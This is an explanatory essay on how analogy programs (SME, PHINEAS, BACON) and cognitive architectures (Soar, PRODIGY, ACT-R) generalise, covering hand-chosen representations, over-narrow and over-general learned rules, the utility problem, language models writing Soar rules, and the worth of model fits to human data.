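Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*, argued that this translation was the hard part. A person describing the solar system could mention moons, comets, the sun's age or the order of the planets. SME's hand-written description left all this out and kept the few relations that the atom shares, with the same names in both descriptions. They wrote that a program's victory is "somewhat hollow" if it finds an analogy because someone has given it the right structures.

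Changing one predicate spoils the worked example. If the comparison under the second CAUSE uses TEMPERATURE instead of MASS, the description has the sun's higher temperature and its pull together causing the planet to revolve. This is wrong physics, but SME cannot detect the error. The two GREATER statements still match, because TEMPERATURE and MASS are both functions, and the match now sits under the CAUSE along with the attraction and the revolving. The mapping that pairs the sun's temperature with the nucleus's mass came a clear second in the original example, but by SME's rules it should now be the best. SME ignored temperature there only because the hand-written description put mass under the CAUSE.

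The choice of names also matters, even when every statement is true. If the description of the atom uses ORBITS instead of REVOLVE, the sun still pairs with the nucleus because two other relations support the pairing. But SME then outputs the electron's revolving as a new conjecture, although the description already contains that fact under another name. If the description also uses PULLS for ATTRACTS and HEAVIER-THAN(nucleus, electron) for the mass comparison, nothing matches and SME finds no analogy.

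Falkenhainer and colleagues had measured how much the program depends on predicate names by letting any predicate match any other. On the comparison of water flow with heat flow, the number of local matches rose from 14 to 74 and the number of global mappings from 3 to 26, with four tied for first place. Two of the four added nonsensical matches to the right answer, such as pairing the beaker's diameter with the fact that coffee is liquid. The other two wrongly paired the difference in diameter with the difference in temperature. Even in this tiny example, systematicity alone could not pick out the right mapping, and the program also needed descriptions whose writer had used the same words for the same relations.

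Chalmers and colleagues made the same complaint about BACON, a program that rediscovered scientific laws from tables of numbers. Given each planet's distance from the sun, $D$, and the time it takes to go around, $P$, BACON looked for a combination that stays constant. If two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio, and if one rose as the other fell, it tried their product. For Earth, Mars and Jupiter, with distances and times measured relative to Earth's, the ratio $D/P$ is 1, 0.81 and 0.44. This falls as $D$ rises, so BACON multiplied the two to get $D^2/P$, which is 1, 1.23 and 2.28. That rises as $D/P$ falls, so BACON multiplied those two to get $D^3/P^2$, which is 1 for all three planets to within rounding, as Kepler's third law states.

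Each step is simple once somebody has supplied a clean table with the two relevant columns. But Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them. Chalmers and colleagues accused BACON's creators of using hindsight by giving the program only the data that later science had shown to matter.

Chalmers and colleagues also argued that no future "representation module" could write the descriptions before SME compared them, because the right description depends on what it is for. The sun's mass matters when comparing it with a nucleus, but its heat matters when comparing it with a furnace. They concluded that building a description and finding a mapping must continually shape each other, as they do in Copycat.

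### The reply

In *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) answered that SME's descriptions usually contain irrelevant and misleading facts, so the program has to choose among many possible mappings. Its description of the solar system does include misleading material, but only one comparison of temperatures, far less than a person would have to set aside. They also pointed out that SME had handled much larger descriptions than Copycat had, including some produced by other programs.

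The best example is PHINEAS, a program by Brian Falkenhainer that learns physical theories by analogy. In one run, it received measurements of a hot horseshoe cooling in water, but it had no theory of heat. It used SME to compare the measurements with a stored case in which water flowed from a beaker to a vial until the pressures were equal. SME paired pressure with temperature and the beaker with the horseshoe. PHINEAS then retrieved its theory of liquid flow and used SME again to apply it to the horseshoe, which produced a new process with a flow rate proportional to the difference in temperature. Nothing in the new situation matched the pipe that the water had flowed through, so SME put in a placeholder. PHINEAS then searched its knowledge of paths and concluded that physical contact probably played the pipe's role.

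PHINEAS is a good answer to the charge that SME can only match what a person has already matched by hand, since nobody had given PHINEAS a theory of heat flow. It is also evidence against the claim that building descriptions and comparing them are inseparable in principle, because SME is a separate component that the larger program calls when it needs a comparison. Forbus and colleagues accept that the two should alternate, but they think researchers can still study each on its own.

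PHINEAS still depended on a human choice, because it described both situations in the vocabulary of a theory of physical processes that Forbus had designed, with terms such as "increasing", "constant" and "greater". The water and the horseshoe looked alike partly because that vocabulary was made to describe flows and changes of this kind. Forbus's choice is easier to defend than writing two descriptions for one analogy, because he made it before anyone thought of the horseshoe and the same terms applied to many problems. SME also produced fewer spurious interpretations from descriptions generated by GIZMO, another such program, than from many that people had written by hand.

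The critics had a similar problem. In a review of *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, Burns (1995) pointed out that a designer writes the codelets in advance.

### Descriptions from drawings and text

Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) still listed hand-coded descriptions and small analogies among the limits of earlier work, including their own. By then, the group had partly solved the first problem for pictures. Andrew Lovett and Forbus combined SME with a system that turns drawn shapes into descriptions of edges, positions and relative sizes. Their model solved Raven's Progressive Matrices, the intelligence test that the RAVEN problems imitate, and in 2017 they reported that it performed at the 75th percentile for American adults. This is much stronger evidence than a handful of chosen examples, because other people had designed the test problems. However, the researchers still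 supplied the figures as drawn shapes and chose which spatial relations the system could detect.

For text, Forbus, Liang and Rabkina (2017) point to Watson, the IBM system that beat champion players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* One of its knowledge bases came from software that extracted more than 900 million grammatical frames from Wikipedia, other encyclopedias and literary works. Watson shows that a machine can produce structured descriptions on a huge scale without a person writing each one. But these frames were shallow. They recorded how the words in a sentence fit together, while SME gains most from statements that connect other statements, such as the CAUSE statement that explains why a planet revolves.

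### When a network learns its own descriptions

A neural network does not need anyone to write ATTRACTS(sun, planet) by hand. Neural Structure Mapping, described in a seminar abstract in *Sensory Content*, is an example close to SME. One network learns to extract relations from raw images of Raven-style puzzles, and a second reasons with those relations in a different domain. The abstract reports high accuracy at isolating the relations. Because the design separates extracting relations from reasoning with them, it counts, like PHINEAS, against the claim that the two stages can never be separated.

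Language models fit the critics' view better because they have no separate module that builds a description and passes it on. A model's internal representation of a word depends on the words around it, so "sun" can have one representation next to "nucleus" and another next to "furnace". Training also removes most of the problem with synonyms. "Orbits" and "revolves around" occur in similar contexts, so a model learns to treat them alike without a programmer linking them.

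The complaint that a person wrote the predicates doesn't apply to language models, but people may still have chosen which facts were relevant. A language model's training text includes many explanations of the atom as a small solar system, so a model that explains the analogy correctly may be repeating what Rutherford and generations of teachers worked out.

A prompt that asks how an atom resembles the solar system also supplies both halves of the analogy. *Spontaneous Analogy by Piggybacking on a Perceptual System* describes mapping as relatively straightforward once the pair is given, and finding the pair as the harder problem. Rutherford started from measurements of how particles scattered off metal foil. A comparable test would be to give a model the scattering data, without mentioning planets, and see whether it proposed a small heavy centre. The data would also have to describe something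 less famous than the atom, or the model might simply recognize the experiment.

The input format is the closest modern equivalent of the choice of predicates for SME. If a researcher gives a model a coloured grid as rows of digits, cells that are side by side stay close together in the text, but cells one above the other end up far apart. This makes a vertical line harder to pick out than a horizontal one, though both are equally easy to see in a picture. The model may therefore fail because of the format, or its success may depend on the researcher finding a format that makes the pattern obvious. Researchers can check for this by presenting the same problem in several equivalent formats, which is the same kind of test as replacing REVOLVE with ORBITS.

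Finally, people also choose the test items. The psychologists who wrote the story of Karla the hawk knew which plot they wanted the stories to share, and they wrote each companion story to keep or break it. Researchers have since given story analogies to GPT models, which have to read ordinary prose and work out the relations themselves. This test is much harder than the one SME faced, but its designers still made sure that each story has one intended match, whereas a person looking for an analogy in ordinary life has no guarantee that a good one exists.

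## Soar: rules learned from solved problems, and how they misapply

Unlike SME, which compares descriptions that someone else supplies, Soar can add to its own knowledge. Whenever it reasons its way out of a difficulty, it can store that reasoning as a new production rule. Whether the rule helps on the next problem depends on which details of the old problem it keeps.

### The decision cycle

Soar treats a problem as a state and a set of operators that change the state. In the water-jug puzzle, for example, a person has a tap, an unmarked 5-litre jug and an unmarked 3-litre jug, and needs exactly 4 litres. The state is the amount of water in each jug, so (5, 2) means 5 litres in the larger jug and 2 in the smaller. The operators are filling a jug, emptying a jug, and pouring one jug into the other until the first is empty or the second is full.

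Soar splits its knowledge of an operator across separate rules (Laird, *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, 2022). Some propose the operator (if a jug is not full, propose filling it), some evaluate it, and some carry it out. The evaluating rules create preferences, such as "this operator is better than that one", "this one is best" or "reject this one".

In each decision cycle, Soar first takes in new information from outside. Rules then describe the situation, propose operators and evaluate them, all firing in parallel until no more rules match. A fixed procedure uses the resulting preferences to select one operator, other rules carry it out, and the cycle starts again.

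Soar reaches an impasse when the agent doesn't know enough to continue, either because no rule proposes an operator, the preferences don't settle which of several operators to choose, or no rule specifies how to carry out the chosen one. Soar then opens a substate, a separate workspace from which the agent can still see the original problem, and runs the same decision cycle there to resolve the impasse. Laird contrasts this with the many AI systems that choose at random or stop when they lack knowledge. A substate can reach an impasse of its own, which opens another substate.

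### From an impasse to a rule

Six moves solve the puzzle:

(0, 0) → (5, 0) → (2, 3) → (2, 0) → (0, 2) → (5, 2) → (4, 3)

Suppose an agent has reached (5, 2). Its rules propose four operators: empty the large jug, empty the small jug, fill the small jug, or pour the large jug into the small one. None of its rules evaluates these moves, so Soar reaches an impasse. In the substate, the agent tries each move on an imagined copy of the jugs and gets (0, 2), (5, 0), (5, 3) and (4, 3). Only the last has 4 litres in a jug, so a rule in the substate marks the pour as best. This settles the choice in the original state, and Soar deletes the substate.

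Soar can also learn from the episode, through a process called chunking. It works backwards through the rules that fired in the substate and collects the facts about the original state that the result depended on. The pour was best because the large jug held 5 litres, the small jug held 2 and had room for 3, and the target was 4. These facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. In simplified Soar notation, the rule might look like this:

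```
sp {prefer-this-pour
   (state <s> ^operator <o> +
              ^target 4)
   (<o> ^name pour ^from <a> ^to <b>)
   (<a> ^contents 5)
   (<b> ^contents 2 ^capacity 3)
   -->
   (<s> ^operator <o> >)}
```

Names in angle brackets are variables. The plus sign means that a rule has proposed the operator, and the ">" in the last line marks it as best. The next time the agent is at (5, 2) with the same target, the rule fires and no impasse occurs.

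Chunking has made the rule somewhat abstract. The rule leaves out the jugs' positions and colours. It also leaves out the large jug's capacity, because the result of pouring from a jug doesn't depend on how much it can hold.

### Rules that are too narrow

The rule still contains four numbers. If the jugs hold 7 and 4 litres and the target is 5, the agent can reach (7, 2), and the winning move is again to pour the large jug into the small one. The reasoning is the same as before. If the first jug contains $a$ litres, and the second contains $b$ and can hold $c$, then pouring until the second is full leaves

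$$a - (c - b)$$

litres in the first, which is 5 − (3 − 2) = 4 in the original puzzle and 7 − (4 − 2) = 5 in the new one. But the learned rule doesn't match, so the agent reaches another impasse, works out the answer again and learns another rule. A rule that is too narrow does not make the agent choose wrongly. It wastes time and fills the memory with near-copies.

Older versions of Soar produced many such rules. According to the online manual's chapter *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, these versions recorded only the values that had matched during the reasoning, so chunking could replace the names of objects with variables but had to keep every other value as it was. Soar 9.6 introduced explanation-based behavior summarization, which also records how the original rules were written, including which parts were variables and what limits the rules placed on them. If an original rule tested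 whether one number was smaller than another, the learned rule keeps that comparison and drops the two particular numbers.

The manual compares the two methods on an agent that does column subtraction. Soar 9.4 learned 1,263 rules. One of them applies only when the agent has to take 7 from 0 and the next two digits to the left are 0 and then 5, as in 500 − 7. Soar 9.6 learned 8 rules, and its counterpart to that rule covers any column where the agent must borrow across a zero.

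Yet Soar 9.6 could still learn the narrow water-jug rule, depending on how the builder handled the arithmetic. If the agent computes $c - b$ with a built-in function in the middle of its reasoning, Soar cannot express that calculation as a condition of a rule. To be safe, chunking fixes the numbers that went into the function and any number compared with its output. But if the builder supplies a table of subtraction facts in working memory and the agent looks the differences up, as the column-subtraction agent does, chunking can keep the lookups as conditions:

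```
sp {prefer-any-such-pour
   (state <s> ^operator <o> +
              ^target <t>
              ^subtraction-fact <f1>
              ^subtraction-fact <f2>)
   (<o> ^name pour ^from <a> ^to <b>)
   (<a> ^contents <x>)
   (<b> ^contents <y> ^capacity <c>)
   (<f1> ^first <c> ^second <y> ^result <room>)
   (<f2> ^first <x> ^second <room> ^result <t>)
   -->
   (<s> ^operator <o> >)}
```

This rule handles the 7-litre and 4-litre jugs, and any others that the table covers. It also works if the target for the original jugs changes to 1 litre. In that case, the last move is to pour a full 3-litre jug into a 5-litre jug that already contains 3. Both agents solve the original puzzle in the same way, so you could not tell them apart by testing them on that puzzle alone.

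### Rules that are too broad

The manual calls a rule over-general if it can apply in situations where the original reasoning would never have occurred. This usually happens because chunking has lost a condition. One cause is recall from semantic memory, a long-term store of facts. If the agent recalls a fact directly into the substate, chunking treats the fact as internal to the substate and leaves it out of the new rule's conditions.

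Suppose the agent can see how much water is in each jug but has to recall how much the second jug holds. The learned rule then omits the condition about capacity and selects pouring the first jug into the second whenever the first contains 5 litres, the second contains 2 and the target is 4. If a 6-litre jug replaces the 3-litre one, the agent can reach (5, 2) by pouring the full 6-litre jug into the 5-litre jug when that already contains 1 litre. The rule then makes it pour the water back, returning it to (1, 6). If it repeats its earlier move, it will alternate between these two states forever, although it could reach 4 litres from (5, 2) in eight moves, starting by emptying the 5-litre jug.

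The broad rule's failure is worse than the narrow rule's, because the broad rule also prevents the reasoning that would have corrected it. Soar looks ahead only when it has no preference, and the broad rule has already given it one.

A learned rule can do harm even when it leads to a correct answer. Tambe and Rosenbloom, in *On the Masking Effect*, point out that once learned rules supply a solution, the system may miss a better one that its original knowledge would have found. For example, the best first move for a target of 4 litres is to fill the 5-litre jug. An agent that learned this without the condition about the target would make the same move when the target was 1 litre. It would then need at least six moves, whereas starting with the 3-litre jug takes four.

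A builder can avoid the memory problem by having the agent recall the fact in the original state, before the impasse. Some builders omit the condition on purpose. An agent that learns from spoken instructions should not need to hear them again each time, so its builder can have it store the instructions and recall them inside the substate, so that chunking leaves them out of the new rule's conditions. The agent's other rules then have to test the relevant features of the situation directly, or the new rule will be too broad.

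The manual lists several other ways a learned rule can lose a condition. For instance, part of the reasoning may happen in the rules that choose between operators inside the substate, and chunking ignores those rules unless the user changes a setting. Soar 9.6 has only one filter that rejects rules from a known source of error, and chunking is off by default. The manual defines a correct rule as one that gives exactly the result the original reasoning would have given, so if the agent reasoned from a mistaken belief about the jugs, a correct rule will repeat the mistake.

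### When learning slows the system down

Even a rule with the right conditions can slow a system down, because the system has to keep checking whether the rule applies. In the 1980s Steven Minton studied this problem in PRODIGY, a planning program that worked out why a choice had succeeded or failed and turned the explanation into a rule for future choices, much as chunking does. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (*Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, 1987) and Minton (*Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, 1988) argued that learned knowledge is useful only if applying it saves more time in total than the system spends testing whether it applies. Researchers came to call the slowdown from learned rules the utility problem.

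Minton's remedy was to have PRODIGY monitor its new rules while solving problems and discard those that took more time than they saved. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, reports that it typically kept only about 20% of them. With these it solved problems two to three times faster in three domains (stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop), which was close to the gain from hand-written rules. Zito-Wolf also notes that Minton had to order the training problems from easy to hard, because complicated examples produced rules too specific to be useful.

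Most of the useful rules came from failures. In *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, Etzioni (1990) traced PRODIGY's success to explanations that are not recursive, which means they do not repeat a step within themselves. An explanation of how to clear three blocks off a fourth repeats one step three times, so a rule that copies it will not cover clearing four blocks off a fifth. Explanations of failure are often shorter and avoid this repetition.

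Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, found the same kind of slowdown in Soar. They ran eight tasks with and without learned rules. Learning reduced the number of actions by a factor of 5 to 14 in every task, but in four of them total rule-matching time did not fall. The worst case was a magic-square puzzle, where the agent took fewer than a sixth as many actions but each needed about 25 times as much matching, so the total rose fourfold. In the water-jug puzzle, total matching time fell by a factor of five. The researchers found only these four slow tasks among several dozen in Soar's history, so the problem was rare.

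Its cause was the general form of the rules. In one of the tasks, an agent has to find a route across a grid. Suppose it solves a problem with a path of four steps, and its description of the grid says only that each point is "connected" to its four neighbours. The rule it learns has a chain of four conditions: the current point connects to a second, the second to a third, and so on to the goal. To test the rule, Soar looks for every way of satisfying the chain. The first condition has 4 partial matches, the second 16, the third 64 and the fourth 256, which makes 340 in all. Without the rule, the agent needed only 4 per step. For a path of length $p$, the number of partial matches is

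$$4 + 4^2 + \dots + 4^p = \frac{4^{p+1} - 4}{3},$$

so a path of ten steps would need about 1.4 million.

Minton's remedy did not suit Soar because Soar's design does not let an agent inspect its own rules and weigh how much computation they take. Tambe and colleagues restricted the language in which builders describe problems, so that no attribute could have more than one value. "Connected" has four values for each point, so the builder must replace it with "up", "down", "left" and "right". The rule for a four-step path then needs only four partial matches, but it covers only one route, such as up, right, up, right. To cover as many pairs of points as the general rule for a path of $p$ steps, the agent needs $(p+1)^2$ such rules, or 25 for four steps. Together, these rules need 100 partial matches for four steps and 1,210 for ten.

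The researchers measured running times in seconds with both kinds of description:

| Task | Several values allowed: before → after learning | Rules learned | One value only: before → after learning | Rules learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-puzzle (sliding tiles) | 28.69 → 34.56 | 11 | 26.67 → 8.88 | 86 |
| Magic square | 13.92 → 18.72 | 5 | 12.62 → 2.72 | 5 |
| Grid | 23.44 → 12.65 | 17 | 19.81 → 3.09 | 142 |
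| Water jug | 21.43 → 3.56 | 11 | 19.84 → 2.25 | 11 |

The restriction made learning worthwhile in every one of these tasks, but on the grid the agent needed 142 rules in place of 17. Tambe and colleagues also chose the extra practice problems by hand so that the agent would learn all the rules it needed, and an agent working alone could not count on getting such problems. As with SME, the builder's vocabulary determines which situations the program treats as the same. An agent that describes its grid with "connected" can transfer one solution to any route of the same length, but one that uses "up" and "right" has to learn each route separately.

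### Who supplies the knowledge

Chunking has a more basic limit, which Zito-Wolf describes for both PRODIGY and Soar. Learning in these systems restates what the system could already work out, so it makes the system faster but cannot add anything that its existing knowledge does not imply. The water-jug agent could learn which pour was best only because somebody had already programmed it with what pouring does.

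This is why large Soar agents have needed so much hand-written knowledge. Laird describes TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot with more than 8,000 rules, and a related program for helicopters as the largest Soar systems ever built. They flew every type of US tactical air mission and could change plans in flight. The obstacle to building larger systems is that somebody has to work out what the rules should be and write them. Space was not the obstacle, since Soar's memories have held millions of items and still responded in real time.

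After 40 years of work on Soar, Laird rates it against a list of abilities that a general agent should have and gives it a plain "no" for common sense. He says that Soar agents do well on specific, well-defined tasks, but that none can start from the architecture and some initial knowledge and grow into a capable agent over a broad range of tasks. Rosie, which learns from a person's instructions in ordinary language, comes closest. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe and Sudoku, by working out the goal, legal moves and special terms of each from what its teacher tells it. But Rosie does not get far without close guidance, and it cannot form new abstract concepts on its own. Copycat had the same limit, since its network never gained a concept.

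Defenders of cognitive architectures usually argue that an architecture is not meant to contain knowledge. Laird applies this even to language. Soar has no special machinery for it, so its language-using agents rely on rules and facts. He assumes that analogy will work the same way. In Copycat and SME, by contrast, analogy is part of the fixed machinery.

The defence is reasonable for TacAir-Soar, since nobody would expect a general theory of the mind to include fighter tactics. It is weaker for common sense. Laird leaves open whether Soar lacks common sense because nobody has supplied the knowledge or because its memories and learning mechanisms could not represent and acquire it. More rules and facts would fix the first problem, but the second would count against the architecture. Building an agent with a large stock of everyday knowledge would help settle the question, but writing that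 much by hand has never been practical.

### Language models as rule writers

A language model has learned a lot of everyday knowledge from text, so it could supply the knowledge that Soar's builders had no time to write. Several researchers have proposed this, including Kirk and colleagues, who described three ways to use language models as sources of knowledge for cognitive systems. In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call these proposals mainly conceptual, with only preliminary experiments, and set out to build a complete working system.

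Their system turns a plain-language description of a problem into Soar rules. One language model writes the rules, with access to a library of Soar's syntax and example programs. Soar runs the rules immediately, which reveals any syntax error or failure to reach the goal. A second model reads the record of the run and suggests improvements, and the first model tries again. The system also adds the best rules so far to the library for later attempts.

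Yuan and colleagues tested the system on water-jug problems, using models from the Gemini and Qwen families. It produced working rules more than 86% of the time. On average, these rules took 1.98 times the minimum number of decision cycles, while the baseline methods took about a thousand times as many cycles as the rules. Some smaller models did better than larger ones. So the models had learned to write valid Soar code and useful preferences, but not reliably or optimally.

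These results are weak evidence of generalization because the water-jug puzzle is one of Soar's standard teaching examples. The library contained rule fragments for the same puzzle, and its first complete example was typically a standard solution from Soar's materials or from an expert. The models therefore started with much of the abstraction already done. A puzzle that Soar's tutorials do not cover would be a harder test.

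Running the rules is a good way to catch those that do not work, but it may miss rules that are too broad. A rule that ignores the second jug's capacity works as long as every test uses the 5-litre and 3-litre jugs, and fails only when a test uses a 6-litre jug.

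## ACT-R: models that fit one task and must predict another

Psychologists use ACT-R, developed by John Anderson and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, to model people in particular experiments. A Soar agent only has to solve the problem, but an ACT-R model also has to take about as long as a person would and make the same kinds of mistakes. The test of generalization is therefore whether a model that matches people in one experiment can predict what they do in another.

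### Facts that fade

ACT-R keeps facts in declarative memory and production rules in procedural memory. A fact is called a chunk (in Soar, the same word means a learned rule). *Modeling paradigms in ACT-R* (Taatgen, Lebiere and Anderson) explains that rules cannot search declarative memory directly. One rule sends a request with a gap in it, such as "3 + 4 = ?". Memory returns a single matching fact, and a second rule uses it.

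Each fact has an activation, which determines whether memory returns it and how quickly:

$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji} + \varepsilon$$

$B_i$ is the base level, which reflects how often and how recently the person has used fact $i$. The sum is the help the fact gets from the current context. $S_{ji}$ is the strength of the link from item $j$ in the current goal to the fact, and $W_j$ is the attention that item receives. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is random noise. The base level is

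$$B_i = \ln\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n} t_k^{-d}\right)$$

where $t_k$ is the time in seconds since the $k$th use and $d$ is the rate of decay, which modellers normally set to 0.5.

Suppose a person used a fact 1, 10 and 100 seconds ago. The three uses contribute 1, 0.316 and 0.1, which add up to 1.416, so $B = \ln 1.416 \approx 0.35$. The most recent use supplies about 70% of the total.

To get a prediction from this number, a modeller needs two more equations, which Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, give as

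$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A-\tau)/s}}, \qquad T = F e^{-A}$$

$P$ is the probability of recalling the fact and $T$ is the time it takes. The threshold $\tau$ is the activation a fact needs to be recalled, $s$ is the amount of noise, and $F$ converts activation into seconds. With a threshold of 0, $s = 0.4$, $F = 0.35$ and no help from context, the person recalls the fact about 70% of the time and takes a quarter of a second. After another 100 seconds without use, $B$ falls to −1.33, the chance of recall is under 4%, and a successful recall takes about 1.3 seconds.

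The context term explains why people are slower to recognize a fact about something they know many facts about. In an experiment described by Anderson and colleagues, participants spent ten days practising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". Some of the people and places appeared in one sentence and others in three. ACT-R sets the strength of a link to $S - \ln(\text{number of facts about the item})$, so an item that appears in three sentences has weaker links to each of them. With a third of the attention on each of the three content words, a sentence whose person and place both appear three times has $\tfrac{2}{3}\ln 3 = 0.73$ less activation than one whose person and place both appear once, which makes its retrieval about twice as slow at any level of practice. Practice raises $B$, so both kinds of sentence get faster and the gap in seconds shrinks. The model's times correlated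 0.986 with the participants' times. The modellers estimated only two numbers from these data, and both convert activation into time, so they cannot improve the correlation.

### Learning from examples without the rule

A request can also return a fact that only roughly matches it. ACT-R lowers the activation of such facts by a penalty that depends on how different they are. Taatgen and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which people ran a simulated sugar factory. Each day they chose a workforce $W$ from 1 to 9, and the factory's output was

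$$O_{\text{today}} = 2W - O_{\text{yesterday}} + (-1, 0 \text{ or } 1 \text{ at random})$$

Participants tried to keep the output at 9 tons. The model has no rule for how the number of workers affects output, and stores each day as an example. If yesterday's output was 7 tons, it looks for a day when output went from 7 to 9. It may instead find a day when output went from 6 to 9 with 8 workers, and so choose 8, which is also the best choice here.

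People hit the target 8 times in the first 40 days and 15 times in the next 40, and the model hit it 9 and 14 times. Afterwards, people could not explain how workers and output were related. The model fits that finding, since it improves without representing the relation. But it should generalize only to situations close to those it has stored. If the target changed to 3 tons, most of its examples would be of little use, while someone who knew the formula could adjust at once.

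### Choosing and merging rules

Several rules may match at the same time, and ACT-R applies only one per step. It chooses by utility:

$$U = PG - C$$

Here $P$ is the estimated probability that the rule will lead to the goal, $G$ is the value of the goal, and $C$ is the expected time to reach the goal. The system updates $P$ and $C$ from its own successes and failures.

In one task, people build a stick of a given length from shorter and longer ones. They can add short sticks until they reach the length, or start with one that is too long and subtract. Suppose subtracting works 80% of the time and takes 5 seconds, adding works 60% of the time and takes 2 seconds, and the goal is worth 20 seconds. Subtracting then has a utility of $0.8 \times 20 - 5 = 11$, and adding has a utility of $0.6 \times 20 - 2 = 10$. With the usual amount of noise, the model subtracts on about 88% of attempts. It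 still tries adding on the rest, so it can detect if adding starts to work better.

ACT-R learns new rules by production compilation, which merges two rules that fire one after the other. If the first rule retrieves 3 times 4 from memory and the second adds the answer to a running total, the merged rule adds 12 whenever the problem calls for 3 times 4. It no longer has to wait for memory, but it applies only to that product. Soar's chunking, by contrast, summarizes all the reasoning that resolved an impasse. A merged rule starts with a low utility, which rises each time the system builds the same rule again, so a combination that occurs only once has little effect.

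### Transfer between text editors

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike argued that learning one skill helps with another only as far as the two share elements. He rejected the belief that learning Latin or mathematics trains the mind in general. Mark Singley and Anderson made Thorndike's idea precise by treating production rules as the elements. They published an experiment on it in 1985 and developed the theory in a 1989 book, *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill*.

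In the experiment, students from a secretarial school used text editors for three hours a day over six days. ED and EDT were line editors, which show one line of text at a time and take typed commands. Emacs shows a page and lets the user move a cursor around it. Some students switched from one line editor to the other after two days, and all but one group moved to Emacs for the last two days.

Students new to ED needed 115 seconds per correction on the first day. Students who had practiced ED for two days needed 44 seconds, and those who had instead practiced EDT for two days needed 46 on their first day with ED. Practicing EDT therefore saved 69 seconds per correction, 97% of the 71 seconds saved by practicing ED itself.

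Singley and Anderson then wrote a set of rules for each editor and counted how many rules the editors shared, giving more weight to those used often. The table compares two models' predictions with the transfer they measured in the time students spent planning rather than typing. A score above 100% means that students who switched editors did slightly better than those who had used the same editor throughout.

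| Stage of the correction | Switch | People | Shared rules | Smaller elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to the line | ED to EDT | 87% | 68% | 81% |
| | EDT to ED | 91% | 75% | 90% |
| | Line editor to Emacs | 61% | 39% | 66% |
| Changing the line | ED to EDT | 105% | 90% | 90% |
| | EDT to ED | 99% | 85% | 92% |
| | Line editor to Emacs | 62% | 27% | 57% |

Shared rules account for most of the transfer between the line editors but only about half of the transfer to Emacs. The last column comes from a finer-grained theory that Taatgen published in 2013 in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*. He argued that a production rule is too large a unit. To delete a line, a user presses control-k in Emacs, types a full stop and d in ED, and types d in EDT. A modeller who writes these as three complete rules may find nothing in common. But the steps are the same in all three editors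 apart from the keystroke. The user checks that the instruction is to delete a line, checks that it is time to decide what to do, sends a keystroke to the hands and moves on to the next stage.

Taatgen's elements each do one small thing, such as comparing two items in working memory or copying an item from one place to another. Every task uses the same set of 1,188 comparisons and 504 copying steps. At first the model retrieves the steps for a task one by one from declarative memory, with details such as "control-k" stored separately. Compilation then merges steps into larger pieces, and pieces that contain no such details can be reused in other tasks.

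One of Taatgen's examples is transfer from counting to a question about animals. Counting from 2 to 5 means recalling that 3 follows 2, checking whether 3 is the last number, and repeating. To decide whether a canary is an animal, the model recalls that a canary is a bird, checks whether "bird" is the category in the question, and repeats. Someone who has learned the first routine has already learned most of the second. This kind of abstraction leaves out the content and keeps the flow of information, and it doesn't require anyone to notice that the tasks are alike. People often fail to notice such similarities. In a well-known study that Taatgen cites, few people given a story about a general who divides his army used it to solve a problem about treating a tumour with radiation.

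The model also predicts that transfer will shrink with long practice, because later learning goes into rules that apply to only one editor. Some earlier studies of other tasks found this pattern.

Taatgen's better numbers are still a fit to results published 28 years earlier, and some of his choices affect those numbers. He simulated only corrections to whole words and lines, which were half of the original tasks. The order of a task's steps has a large effect on transfer, so his program reorders the lists of steps for a new task to overlap as much as possible with the old ones. He argues that people would also try to reuse what they know. That is plausible, but the reordering raises the predicted transfer, and he did not test it separately.

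### What a good fit is worth

Roberts and Pashler's *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000) attacked psychology's general habit of supporting theories with good fits. The complaint that architectures can fit any result may apply to any model with adjustable parameters. To judge a fit, a reader also needs to know which results the theory rules out, how firmly the data exclude those results, and whether other results were ever likely. Vanpaemel's *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior* (2020) describes this requirement as a strong test, one that the theory might plausibly have failed.

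ACT-R modellers have raised the problem themselves. A modeller can change a program's timing without adding to its list of free parameters. Taatgen and van Rijn, in *Nice Graphs, Good R2, but Still a Poor Fit?*, point out that if the program is 50 milliseconds too fast, the modeller can add a production rule, and if it is 200 milliseconds too fast, the modeller can add a glance at the screen.

Taatgen and van Rijn also give a case in which the better-fitting model was wrong. Sixteen students learned to reproduce intervals of 2 and 3.1 seconds, always alternating between them. The experimenters then gradually changed the length that counted as correct for the long interval. The students' short intervals drifted too, although their correct length had not changed. The researchers simulated this with two versions of one memory model that differed only in their parameters. Version A fit better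 than version B on three of four standard measures and tied on the fourth.

But when they measured what influenced each response, version A differed greatly from the students. After hearing that a short interval had been too short, students lengthened the next one by about 110 milliseconds, while version A added 487 and version B added 170. Version A also barely used its memories of earlier intervals, which influenced the students strongly. Overreacting to feedback was a shortcut that let it match the average curve used as the test. The comparison is weaker evidence for version B than it seems, though, because Taatgen and van Rijn had tuned that version to match those same influences.

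The usual defence of ACT-R is that its parameters stay the same from task to task, so a modeller cannot choose them freely each time. The best example is the decay rate of 0.5. Anderson and colleagues admit that the threshold $\tau$ and the time factor $F$ vary a lot between models, but report that the two are linked by $F = 0.35e^{\tau}$, so fixing one fixes the other. Other values are less settled. Anderson and colleagues give the typical noise in memory as about 0.4, and Taatgen and colleagues as about 0.25. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a tutorial by an outsider, criticizes even the treatment of decay for changing between publications without explanation. *Capturing Dynamic Performance in a Cognitive Model* (2022) assumes the opposite of stable parameters, that those behind a person's behaviour are "in constant flux", and offers a quicker way to estimate them for individuals.

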